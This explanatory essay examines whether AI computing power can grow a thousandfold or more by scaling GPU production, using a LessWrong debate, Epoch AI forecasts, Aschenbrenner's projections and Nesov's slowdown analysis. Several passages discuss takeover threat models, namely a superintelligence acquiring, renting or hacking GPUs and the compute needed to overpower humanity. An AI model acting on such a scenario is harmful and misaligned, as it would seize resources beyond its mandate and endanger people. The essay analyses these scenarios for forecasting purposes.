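# Can AI gain many orders of magnitude of compute by scaling GPU production?

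## What the question asks and how computing power is counted

Developers train and run modern AI systems on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used GPUs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The supply of computing power for AI ("compute") therefore depends on how much a small number of factories can produce. Whether that supply could grow by many orders of magnitude, and how fast, matters for the larger AI safety question of how suddenly AI might become far more capable than people. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and "many" here means three or more, so growth of at least a thousandfold.

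The question comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In April 2023, Jacob Cannell (jacob_cannel), a programmer with a background in deep learning and graphics hardware, posted *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. The post attacked a scenario that Cannell attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for predicting that AI will cause human extinction. In that scenario, a roughly human-level AI rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient, and kills everyone within days or hours. Cannell saw little room for such gains, partly because he thought the human brain was close to the physical limits on how little energy a computation needs. He had argued in an earlier post (jacob_cannel, *Brain Efficiency*) that if this is right, an AI would use up most of the possible efficiency gains just in matching the brain, and would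 progress more slowly after that. A reply post, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputed the physics, and the argument about GPUs began in the comments on that reply.

There, Cannell asked where the many orders of magnitude were supposed to come from. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered, "I mean, you just make more GPUs." He also suggested more exotic options, such as optical links between chips and computing with lab-grown brain tissue. Cannell replied with three claims about GPUs. Nvidia and TSMC could not easily raise output by many orders of magnitude, and even one would take time. In datacenters, compute grows sublinearly with spending, so ten times the money buys less than ten times the compute. And training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had already used a noticeable fraction of Nvidia's output of flagship GPUs, its top datacenter chips.

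The two men were arguing about whether an AI could become vastly more capable in a short time. If the amount of hardware can grow quickly, an AI could do so without extraordinary gains in efficiency. Otherwise, the physical limits that Cannell wrote about would start to constrain it.

Read literally, though, they hardly contradict each other. Habryka said that the growth was feasible but gave no date, and Cannell, who did not call it impossible, said that it would take time and resources. Habryka complained that Cannell kept switching between current and future technology, and Cannell blamed readers who stretched his near-term arguments into the far future. Cannell forecast mostly smooth progress, with a "singularity" around 2048. How feasible the growth is therefore depends heavily on the time allowed. A thousandfold rise within three years requires tenfold growth every year. The same rise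 over the 25 years from 2023 to 2048 requires growth of about 32% a year, which would be unremarkable for a young industry.

### Three things that "efficiency" can mean

In Cannell's account of the scenario, the AI increases its "computational efficiency (intelligence/$, intelligence/J, etc)". This phrase combines measures that can change independently, and the argument about GPUs adds another, total compute, which is the number of operations that all the available chips can perform. Compute per dollar is the number of those operations a buyer gets for each dollar, and compute per joule is the number the chips perform for each joule of energy.

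A second factory identical to the first doubles total compute but doesn't change compute per dollar or compute per joule. A price cut raises only compute per dollar. A better chip design may raise all three. The thermodynamic limits in the original dispute apply only to compute per joule. Habryka could dismiss them because they limit how efficient each chip can be but don't limit the number of chips.

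The three have grown at very different speeds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar, counting only the price of the chip, has doubled only about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. It gives the growth in energy efficiency as both "roughly 40%" a year and a doubling every 2.7 years. Those figures don't quite agree, since doubling every 2.7 years is about 29% a year, but both are far below the growth in total compute. Most of that growth has to come from buyers spending more.

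Making more GPUs directly raises only total compute, but it could also change compute per dollar. A larger production run could raise compute per dollar by spreading the cost of designing a chip over more units. Scaling up could also lower it, because a rush of orders can raise the price of scarce parts, as AI demand did for memory chips in 2025, and a larger cluster may need more equipment to connect its chips. Cannell's use of the word "sublinear" assumes that the added costs will outweigh the savings, and that assumption needs testing against real costs.

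Any such test has to specify which costs it includes. The prices in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, cover the chip but leave out most of the servers, networking and buildings around it. One industry estimate from May 2023, which Epoch AI cites, put Nvidia's H100 at about $24,000 as a bare GPU and about $34,000 with its share of the server, excluding the building. Energy figures also have to specify what they include, because a datacenter typically draws about twice the rated power of the chips inside it.

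### The arithmetic of a training run

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these that a chip performs per second. Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training one model, and four numbers determine it:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

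Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Regulators use the same formula. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has duties under the EU's AI Act, which singles out models above a certain amount of training compute. In one of their worked examples, a developer trained a language model for 370,000 GPU-hours (1.33 billion chip-seconds) on H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

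The guidelines offer a second method, which needs no knowledge of the hardware. For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). By this method, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is an error of only about a tenth of an order of magnitude.

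For example, a training run on 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, at 40% utilisation for 10⁷ seconds (a little under four months), uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten times as many chips, each three times as fast, would raise that thirtyfold, to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. The tenfold increase contributes 1 and the threefold increase about 0.5, for a total of about 1.5.

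Some of these factors can increase only a little. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so in this example it can rise by at most a factor of 2.5. Extending the run to a full year multiplies the total by about three. Together these give a roughly eightfold increase, which is less than one order of magnitude and assumes full utilisation, which no real cluster reaches. A thousandfold increase would therefore require a further factor of about 125 from more chips or faster ones.

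### Counting from the supply side

AI chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI's database converts every AI chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's, using dense 8-bit operations (calculations on 8-bit numbers, with no credit for skipping zeros). Google's seventh-generation TPU, the company's own AI chip, can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

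Output measured in H100-equivalents can rise faster than the number of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom, which handles production of Google's TPUs, increased its shipments by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips. In H100-equivalents, shipments doubled to two million because the newer chips were more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Scaling GPU production can therefore mean making more chips or making better ones, and the two have different bottlenecks.

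The unit is imperfect, partly because it is based on specifications, and real performance can differ from them. It also depends on numerical precision: halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so an H100 that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers does about twice that with 8-bit ones. Comparing figures at different precisions can therefore introduce a false factor of two. Raw speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for running a finished model. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

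With output in H100-equivalents, the formula for training compute takes a form that starts from the factories:

**compute for one run = yearly output in H100-equivalents × share given to the run × duration**

Converting the answer into FLOP then requires the speed of an H100 and the utilisation, which the table below takes as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40%. The table's other figures are invented to keep the sums easy. For scale, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accumulated stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

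| | Earlier run | Later run | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output (H100-equivalents) | 10 million | 100 million | 10 | 1.0 |
| Share given to the run | 2% | 10% | 5 | 0.7 |
| Duration (seconds) | 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 | 0.3 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 100 | 2.0 |

Half of the gain in the table, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from giving one run a larger share of the chip supply for longer, rather than from making more chips. This source of growth is limited. Once a run has 10% of the supply, its share can grow only tenfold before a single model takes the whole year's output. This is why Cannell's remark about GPT-4 matters. If the largest runs already take a noticeable fraction of the supply, they cannot keep growing much faster than the supply does.

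The formula simplifies the timing of chip use. Chips last for several years, so a developer can accumulate hardware from more than one year's production, and its "share" could in principle exceed 100%. When output is growing fast, older chips raise the share only modestly, because the most recent years' production makes up most of the stock. A delivered chip may also wait some time before it is installed and switched on, which lowers the share.

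### From design to datacenter

An AI chip starts as a set of design files, which take a company such as Nvidia a year or longer to produce, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from an AI policy think tank. TSMC then builds the design on wafers, silicon discs typically 300 mm across that each hold many chips. For the finest layers it needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit in a packaging process called CoWoS. Server makers mount these units, often eight to a server or 72 to a rack, and datacenter operators wire the servers together and supply electricity and cooling. Output grows "only as fast as the slowest link", according to Epoch AI,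 so all these stages have to expand together.

Habryka argues that nothing prevents people, or AIs, from building far more of every link in this chain, so production can grow enormously. Cannell argues that the chain grows slowly and that each further step costs more than the one before. A third position is that growth stays slow only until AI systems design the chips and run the factories themselves. Habryka pointed towards this view later in the thread, when he said that the thing to watch was how fast an advanced AI could improve hardware and software.

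## The case that GPU production can grow by many orders of magnitude

Habryka gave a fuller version of his argument in the comments under jacob_cannel's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he wrote that a superintelligence could just "make a brain the size of a factory". Human brains use only a tiny part of the energy people produce, so an AI could use vastly more power than a brain does without straining the supply.

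Buyers want compute per dollar, and Habryka pointed out that packing more transistors into chips has just been the best way to get it so far. On this view, if that stops working, manufacturers can scale "horizontally" by producing more GPUs. He thought that even a very ambitious project would need the output of only perhaps ten power plants, and that the central bottleneck was GPU production rather than energy. Cannell agreed that energy would not be a tight limit for the first human-level AIs, but thought it would be for a superintelligence.

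### How much room physics leaves

Habryka estimated that 10 to 20 orders of magnitude of energy and materials are still available on Earth's surface. In another comment, he estimated the total improvement available without denser chips at 10 to 30 orders of magnitude. He showed no calculation for either range, and the one for Earth looks too high.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, calculates how much chip production could grow if energy is the limit. AI chips used about 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity at the time. Raising that share to 10–30% would give them 100 times as much energy, and solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together that is a factor of 300,000, or between five and six orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's energy, which would require solar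 panels in space, would add about nine more.

A cruder check also puts the limit below Habryka's minimum of ten orders of magnitude. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which is less than eight orders of magnitude more than the roughly 3 gigawatts of capacity that AI datacenters in North America had at the end of 2023. Better chips could close the gap, since Forethought allows about six orders of magnitude for gains in energy efficiency, but Habryka's argument was supposed to work without better chips.

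Five orders of magnitude would still be more than enough for thousandfold growth, the minimum that counts as "many". But at 2025 energy efficiency, a thousand times as many AI chips would use between one and three times the world's electricity supply.

None of this shows how fast production could grow. Habryka expected "enormous hardware progress over the next few decades", and conceded that a new AI would be unlikely to start by changing how people manufacture semiconductors. Anyone who expects growth of many orders of magnitude within a few years needs a forecast of how much factories can build by then.

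### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. The training compute of the largest models was then growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak (twofold a year) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). Epoch AI asked whether this growth could technically continue until 2030, and estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

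| Constraint | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 to 45 GW for one run spread across US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
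| Latency | Unavoidable delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

The ranges are 80% confidence intervals. The range for data is the widest because nobody knew how much a model could learn from images and video once text ran short. The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which is generated by AI models. Using it might remove the data limit but would take more compute. Latency matters because a model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts on the next, so adding chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely.

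Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The largest runs would also reach that level if they kept growing fourfold a year for six years from mid-2024. Epoch AI thought power was likely to become the limit first, followed by chips.

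### From factory output to a single run

Epoch AI's chip estimate starts with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reportedly shipped 3.76 million datacenter GPUs of all kinds in 2023, and forecasts for 2024 included 1.5 to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI then assumed that the number of GPU dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

That range comes from packaging and memory, the two stages that limited output at the time. TSMC planned to raise its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 35,000 a year later, and then by 60% a year through 2026. Growth forecasts for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were similar, at 45% to 60% a year. Wafers for the processors themselves looked plentiful, since two million H100s would take only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the process that makes them.

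Chips also get faster, by an assumed 44% a year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives output growth, measured in H100-equivalents, of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, or 43-fold to 570-fold over six years.

One developer gets only part of the world's supply of AI chips. At the start of 2024, the best-supplied company, probably Google, held about a third. Epoch AI expected such a company to use about 80% of its chips for training. It reasoned that if serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did, and this year's training takes four times as much, then training uses four-fifths of the total. The company would therefore train on about 26% of the world's AI chips, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%.

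A simplified calculation shows where the central estimate comes from. Suppose factories make two million H100s in 2024, and each year after that they make 60% more chips and each new chip is 44% faster, so total output grows 2.3-fold a year. They would then have made about 230 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029 and 530 million by the end of 2030. A 26% share would be between 60 and 140 million, a range that includes Epoch AI's central figure of 100 million. At 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, 100 million H100-equivalents would complete a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over four months.

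That is more than four times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible overall, so the chip supply has some slack. Epoch AI calculated that the limit would rise about tenfold if TSMC devoted all of its most advanced capacity to AI chips and packaging and memory kept up.

But the 10,000-fold figure describes growth in the compute for one training run, and factory output grows much less. The number of dies rises between 5-fold and 64-fold in six years (0.7 to 1.8 orders of magnitude), and faster chips add almost one more order of magnitude. The total is 1.6 to 2.8 orders of magnitude, so even the most favourable case is less than a thousandfold increase. The rest of the growth in training compute has to come from using a larger share of the chips for one run, training for longer, and calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

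### Later versions of the forecast

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2025 with *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It extends the trends from a later starting point and projects models with 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models of 2025. It estimates that a suitable cluster would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI considered several reasons growth might stop before 2030, including a loss of investor confidence and shortages of chips or energy, and found none of them compelling.

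Part of the growth in the largest training runs would come from using a larger share of the available chips. Epoch AI expected the installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold in five years. A run 1,000 times larger would therefore need about 16 times the previous share. The largest runs of 2025 used about 2.5% of installed capacity while they lasted, so by 2030 they would use about 40%. That is the top of the range Epoch AI considered plausible in 2024, so the share could rise little further.

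Epoch AI has also published a more sceptical essay, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites. Lead time is the delay between deciding to build something and being able to use it.

The 2024 projection has nevertheless become a standard reference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, relies on it in discussing chip supply. According to the report, chip production could support a run with 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, ten times what the existing trend requires. Chip shortages are therefore unlikely to stop the trend before 2030, "if investment is sustained". The 100,000 figure comes from Epoch AI's study, so it does not independently confirm the study's projection. It is about twice Epoch AI's central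 estimate for chips, but well within the estimate's range.

The same assessment includes two smaller figures that are easy to confuse with this one: a forecast that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, and a 3,000-fold increase if the current trend continues. Both use recent models as the baseline instead of GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth produces a 125-fold increase after three years and about a 3,000-fold increase after five, so the two figures may differ only because they cover different periods.

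### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that the training compute of the largest models would keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, and that total investment in AI would double every year. He attached dates to the results, which he stressed were rough.

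| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost of that cluster | Its power | Yearly AI investment, worldwide | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion | 5–10 million |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion | tens of millions |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion | about 100 million |
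| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions |

In Aschenbrenner's projection, the largest cluster grows by four orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2030. Chip shipments grow by only about two orders of magnitude between 2024 and 2030, so the biggest projects here also expand partly by taking a larger share of the chips. His power figures are high because he allowed for little improvement in energy efficiency. Epoch AI assumed more efficient chips, lower precision and longer runs, so it expected a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's to need about 6 GW.

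The first rows can now be checked. The cluster he expected in 2024 certainly existed by September 2025, when Epoch AI reported clusters of more than 100,000 H100s and training runs that drew more than 100 MW. For 2026, the plans at least match his forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 1.2 GW OpenAI site and a Meta site in Louisiana that should exceed 2 GW.

Judging by Meta, spending has risen at close to the pace Aschenbrenner assumed. He expected the company's capital investments to exceed $40 billion in 2024. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) quotes Meta's guidance for 2026 as $125–145 billion. That is slightly less than doubling each year, although not all of the money goes to AI.

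His estimate of chip shipments in 2024 was probably too high. The world's accumulated stock was only a little over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If ten million of those had shipped in 2024, only about five million would be left for all other years combined, including 2025, when output was much higher. A figure at or below the bottom of his range fits the total better.

Training runs have fallen further behind his trend, which implied a run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. Epoch AI's fourfold growth implied about 8 × 10²⁶ by August of that year. As of mid-2026, the largest run with a public estimate was Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs may exist. Still, these figures suggest that companies have bought hardware roughly on schedule but used much of it for purposes other than a single very large training run.

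### What the growth depends on

All of these forecasts depend on investors continuing to pay. Epoch AI largely set that question aside in 2024, but argued that spending trillions of dollars could make sense if AI became able to replace human workers, because the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour. By Aschenbrenner's figures, $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP, far above the Apollo programme's peak of 0.4%, but private investment in British railways between 1841 and 1850 totalled about 40% of one year's GDP. So an economy can invest on this scale, but investors have to expect large enough returns, and a disappointing generation of models could change their minds.

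Suppliers also have to be willing to expand. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a forecast of how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist, points out that chipmakers have met demand for half a century, and so expects demand, more than supply, to limit the number of such systems. But Aschenbrenner thought TSMC's biggest obstacle might be a lack of ambition, since the company expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year. Making hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would take dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and the total could pass $1 trillion with memory, packaging and networking. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so a company that wants to open one in 2030 has to commit by 2027 at the latest.

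For a while, TSMC can avoid this problem by moving existing capacity from phones and other products to AI. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI chips took 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced wafers in 2024. Raising that share to 100% would multiply AI chip output by 10 to 20, but TSMC can only do this once. He forecast that AI would need the equivalent of all that 2024 capacity by about 2028. Growth after that requires new factories. TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, and Epoch AI estimated that it might grow by 27% a year if the company raised its capital spending by 50% annually. At 27% a year, capacity would take almost ten years to grow by another factor of ten.

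If each chip also became 44% faster every year, the wait would shrink to about four years. This is optimistic, because some of the gain in speed comes from putting more silicon into each chip, which uses more of each wafer. As Aschenbrenner noted, Nvidia's B100 is effectively two H100s joined together.

Finally, every component has to keep pace with GPU production, and memory may not. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, parent of the memory maker SK Hynix, said in 2026 that the memory shortage would last until 2030 and that capacity would double in five years, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. Doubling in five years means growing about 15% a year, half the lowest rate Epoch AI assumed for GPUs. HBM can grow faster than memory as a whole because manufacturers can convert production lines for ordinary memory, as they did in 2024,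 but each conversion leaves less ordinary memory for phones, computers and the servers that house the GPUs.

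## The case that even one order of magnitude is slow

Cannell doubted that chip factories (fabs) could supply many orders of magnitude more compute, because computing had not grown that way before. In the comments under his *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argued that the big gains in compute per dollar had come from shrinking transistors, "not using ever more of earth's resources to produce fabs & chips". When transistors shrink, more of them fit on a wafer, so each wafer carries more computing power. A company that builds a second factory has to pay again for machines, silicon and electricity. Cannell called growth from building more factories "very slow" and said it fitted the gradual takeoff he expected.

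He also thought there was little room left to shrink transistors. By his figures, the TSMC process behind Nvidia's GPUs packed a little over 10¹⁰ transistors into a square centimetre, and the practical limit was about 5 × 10¹¹, so density could rise at most 50-fold. The energy needed to switch a transistor could fall only from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a factor of 2.5. A chip at the density limit would therefore give off about 20 times as much heat per square centimetre at the same speed. Its owner would have to leave much of it switched off or pay for elaborate cooling.

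Even while shrinking transistors still worked, large gains in energy efficiency took decades. In the thread under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell compared a gain of six orders of magnitude in energy efficiency to the gap between Intel's 286 processor and Nvidia's RTX 4090. That improvement took 40 years, or about 41% a year, which is one order of magnitude every six or seven years.

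An AI in a hurry might instead try to get chips that already exist. Cannell thought buying them was "far far too slow" to provide even one order of magnitude, and that renting or hacking ten times more GPUs was largely unrealistic. He said he knew this from running one of the larger GPU rental markets and talking to many suppliers. He gave no figures, so the claim rests on his word. It can't hold for everyone, since a small company with a hundred GPUs could probably rent a thousand. But a developer that already uses more than a tenth of the world's suitable chips cannot find ten times as many at any price.

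### A million GPUs and one gigawatt

Habryka had suggested that a single power plant could probably run an AI capable of disempowering humanity. Cannell called this "wildly ridiculous". He estimated that a typical plant, which produces one gigawatt, could power a datacenter of roughly a million GPUs. Frontier, then the largest officially ranked supercomputer, had about 30,000, and outside estimates put the cluster that trained GPT-4 at about the same size. Cannell described the hypothetical datacenter as 50 to 100 times larger, but his GPU counts give a factor of only about 33.

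He thought it would cost more than $100 billion. He estimated that Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 high-end datacenter GPUs a year, so Nvidia would have to grow about tenfold and TSMC perhaps twofold. The resulting models would cost proportionally more to run, so he wasn't sure the project would pay off.

Some of these inputs were too pessimistic. In the other thread, Cannell gave a much looser bound on Nvidia's yearly output, less than a million high-end GPUs, and Nvidia reportedly shipped 3.76 million datacenter GPUs of all kinds in 2023. TSMC also would not have needed to double its capacity to make the processors, since on Epoch AI's figures a million H100s would take only about 2.5% of its capacity on the relevant process. Existing factories could have made the processors if TSMC had prioritized AI chips over other products, though packaging and memory would still have had to expand.

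Cannell's more extreme calculation was for an AI that could overpower humanity. He supposed that a well-designed AI needs about 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts to match one human brain, and that the superintelligence in Yudkowsky's scenario must match ten billion brains. That comes to 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, roughly 30 times the world's electricity generation. If nanotechnology made computers a million times more efficient, as Cannell took Yudkowsky to assume, the same intelligence would need only about 100 megawatts. He concluded that the sudden scenario depends on such a breakthrough, because nobody could substitute enough GPUs for it in the near term.

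A commenter replied that nobody would defend the figure of ten billion brains, and that it was at least five orders of magnitude too high. The commenter wrote that even ten million simulated people would probably be enough, since people waste so much effort coordinating with one another. By Cannell's ratios, ten million brains need 100 million GPUs and 100 gigawatts, the size of the cluster Aschenbrenner projected for 2030. Cutting ten billion by five orders of magnitude leaves 100,000 brains, which need a million GPUs and one gigawatt, the same as the datacenter in Cannell's first example.

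So the required number of GPUs varies by three to five orders of magnitude depending on how much compute is dangerous, which is more than any forecast expects factories to add this decade. Cannell accepted part of the objection. He wrote that taking over the world would probably require less than his figure, which described an AI with more total intelligence than humanity. But he thought something on that scale would be needed to invent a much better kind of computing hardware quickly, because the work would be comparable to all the thinking that has gone into today's chip factories.

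### Weeks, years and decades

Cannell conceded that brute force can partly make up for inefficient hardware, and that AIs will eventually become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster and using far more power. He expected compute per dollar to keep improving somewhat even after transistors stop shrinking. He also calculated that if computers ever match the brain's efficiency, at about 10 watts per brain, a one-gigawatt power plant could run 100 million human-level minds.

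But Cannell denied that any of this could happen within the days or hours of Yudkowsky's scenario. He saw only three ways for an AI to improve itself so much so fast: much better software on existing chips, much better chips from existing factories, or an entirely new way of making chips. All three, he wrote, depend on "near term engineering practicality". Extra GPUs that arrive over several years don't help such an AI and may hinder it, because everyone else gets more hardware and more capable AI in the meantime and so becomes harder to overpower.

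Habryka was thinking of a longer period. When Cannell mentioned the 100 million minds, Habryka thought he was admitting that a single plant was already enough. Cannell explained that he meant hypothetical brain-like chips, which would take enormous progress to build. Habryka answered that this progress would probably come over the next few decades, so it was no real obstacle. He agreed that nobody can build new hardware in a few weeks without nanotechnology, but added that anyone with nanotechnology could build new factories that quickly too. He was concerned with what happens after AI passes the human level. He described Yudkowsky as believing that the world would not then get "many decades" with AIs only slightly smarter than people.

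Both men expected almost no new GPUs over a few weeks and vastly more computing power over several decades. They disagreed about the years in between, but neither gave a growth rate for them. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, growing by an order of magnitude takes two and a half years, which is far too slow for a takeoff within days but would allow three orders of magnitude in the eight years after 2023.

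Another commenter defended the gradual view by pointing to the compute needed for training. Under the usual scaling rules, a larger model needs proportionally more data, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. If a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a model 10,000 times larger would take 10³⁶ FLOP, about five million times what Epoch AI considered feasible for a single run by 2030. The commenter expected smaller AIs to make human labour obsolete long before anyone trained a "brain the size of a factory". This is a good argument against a sudden jump to that size, but not a reason to worry less about the smaller AIs.

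### Gains that can be used only once

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, added growth rates to the sceptical case. Nesov compared the cluster behind GPT-4, which had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with the site OpenAI's partners were building in Abilene, Texas. Abilene was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in 2026. That would be about a 160-fold increase in raw speed over four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

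Most of that growth came from spending. Compute per dollar, counting servers and networking as well as chips, rose only about 1.4-fold a year. The cost of a leading training system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion for Abilene, or about 2.35-fold a year. If that continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov found borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably could not happen unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as compute per dollar, 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take another 22 years, until 2050, to grow 2,000-fold again.

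A commenter reached a similar result from the side of the factories, by splitting growth in the largest training run into three parts:

**1.35 (computing speed per area of chip) × 1.65 (area of AI chips produced) × 1.5 (share of those chips in one run) ≈ 3.3 a year**

These factors are another way of counting the growth in spending, because that spending buys the extra chips and the larger share. Multiplying the two would count the same growth twice.

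The second and third factors contain gains that can happen only once. Production of AI chips could grow by 65% a year because TSMC was moving capacity from phones and other products. At that pace, the one-off 10- to 20-fold increase that Aschenbrenner's figures allow would take 4.5 to 6 years. After that, production can grow only as fast as companies build factories. The share of chips used in one training run is also limited. If it was about 2.5% in 2025, as Epoch AI estimated, growth of 1.5-fold a year would take it to 40% in about seven years and to an impossible 100% in nine.

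For the years after these gains, the commenter's best guess was 1.3-fold growth in production and 1.2-fold growth in speed per area, or 1.56-fold overall. But the commenter said both factors could easily be 1.2, which would give 1.44-fold growth, close to Nesov's figure. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters. Its dates assume that each rate starts in 2028 and then stays constant.

| What grows | Growth per year | Time for tenfold | Time for thousandfold | Thousandfold reached |
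|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, near-term rate (1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5) | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 5.7 years | about 2034 |
| All AI chips, near-term rate (1.35 × 1.65) | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years | 8.6 years | about 2037 |
| Commenter's long-run rate (1.3 × 1.2) | 1.56-fold | 5.2 years | 15.5 years | about 2043 |
| Nesov's rate with flat spending | 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 20.5 years | about 2048 |
| More factories but no better chips | 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 26.3 years | about 2054 |

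The second row is the most relevant to Habryka's remark about making more GPUs, because it excludes growth in the share of chips used in one run. A thousandfold increase by the table's dates would require a new source of growth, because the one-time gains behind both near-term rates would run out first. But tenfold growth takes two to three years at those rates, and factories can deliver much of it by switching from other products. Cannell was right that one order of magnitude takes time, but the slow growth he described doesn't fully set in until the spare capacity is gone.

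### How firm the slowdown is

Several commenters thought Nesov had overstated how sharply growth would slow, because competition should reduce Nvidia's profit on training systems once demand stops outgrowing supply. Nesov accepted this but said it changed little. He put the avoidable margin at no more than 60% of a system's cost. Removing all of it would buy 2.5 times as much compute for the same money and save 2.8 of the 22 years. The price cut would also happen only once, and if it came before 2030, growth afterwards would look even slower by comparison.

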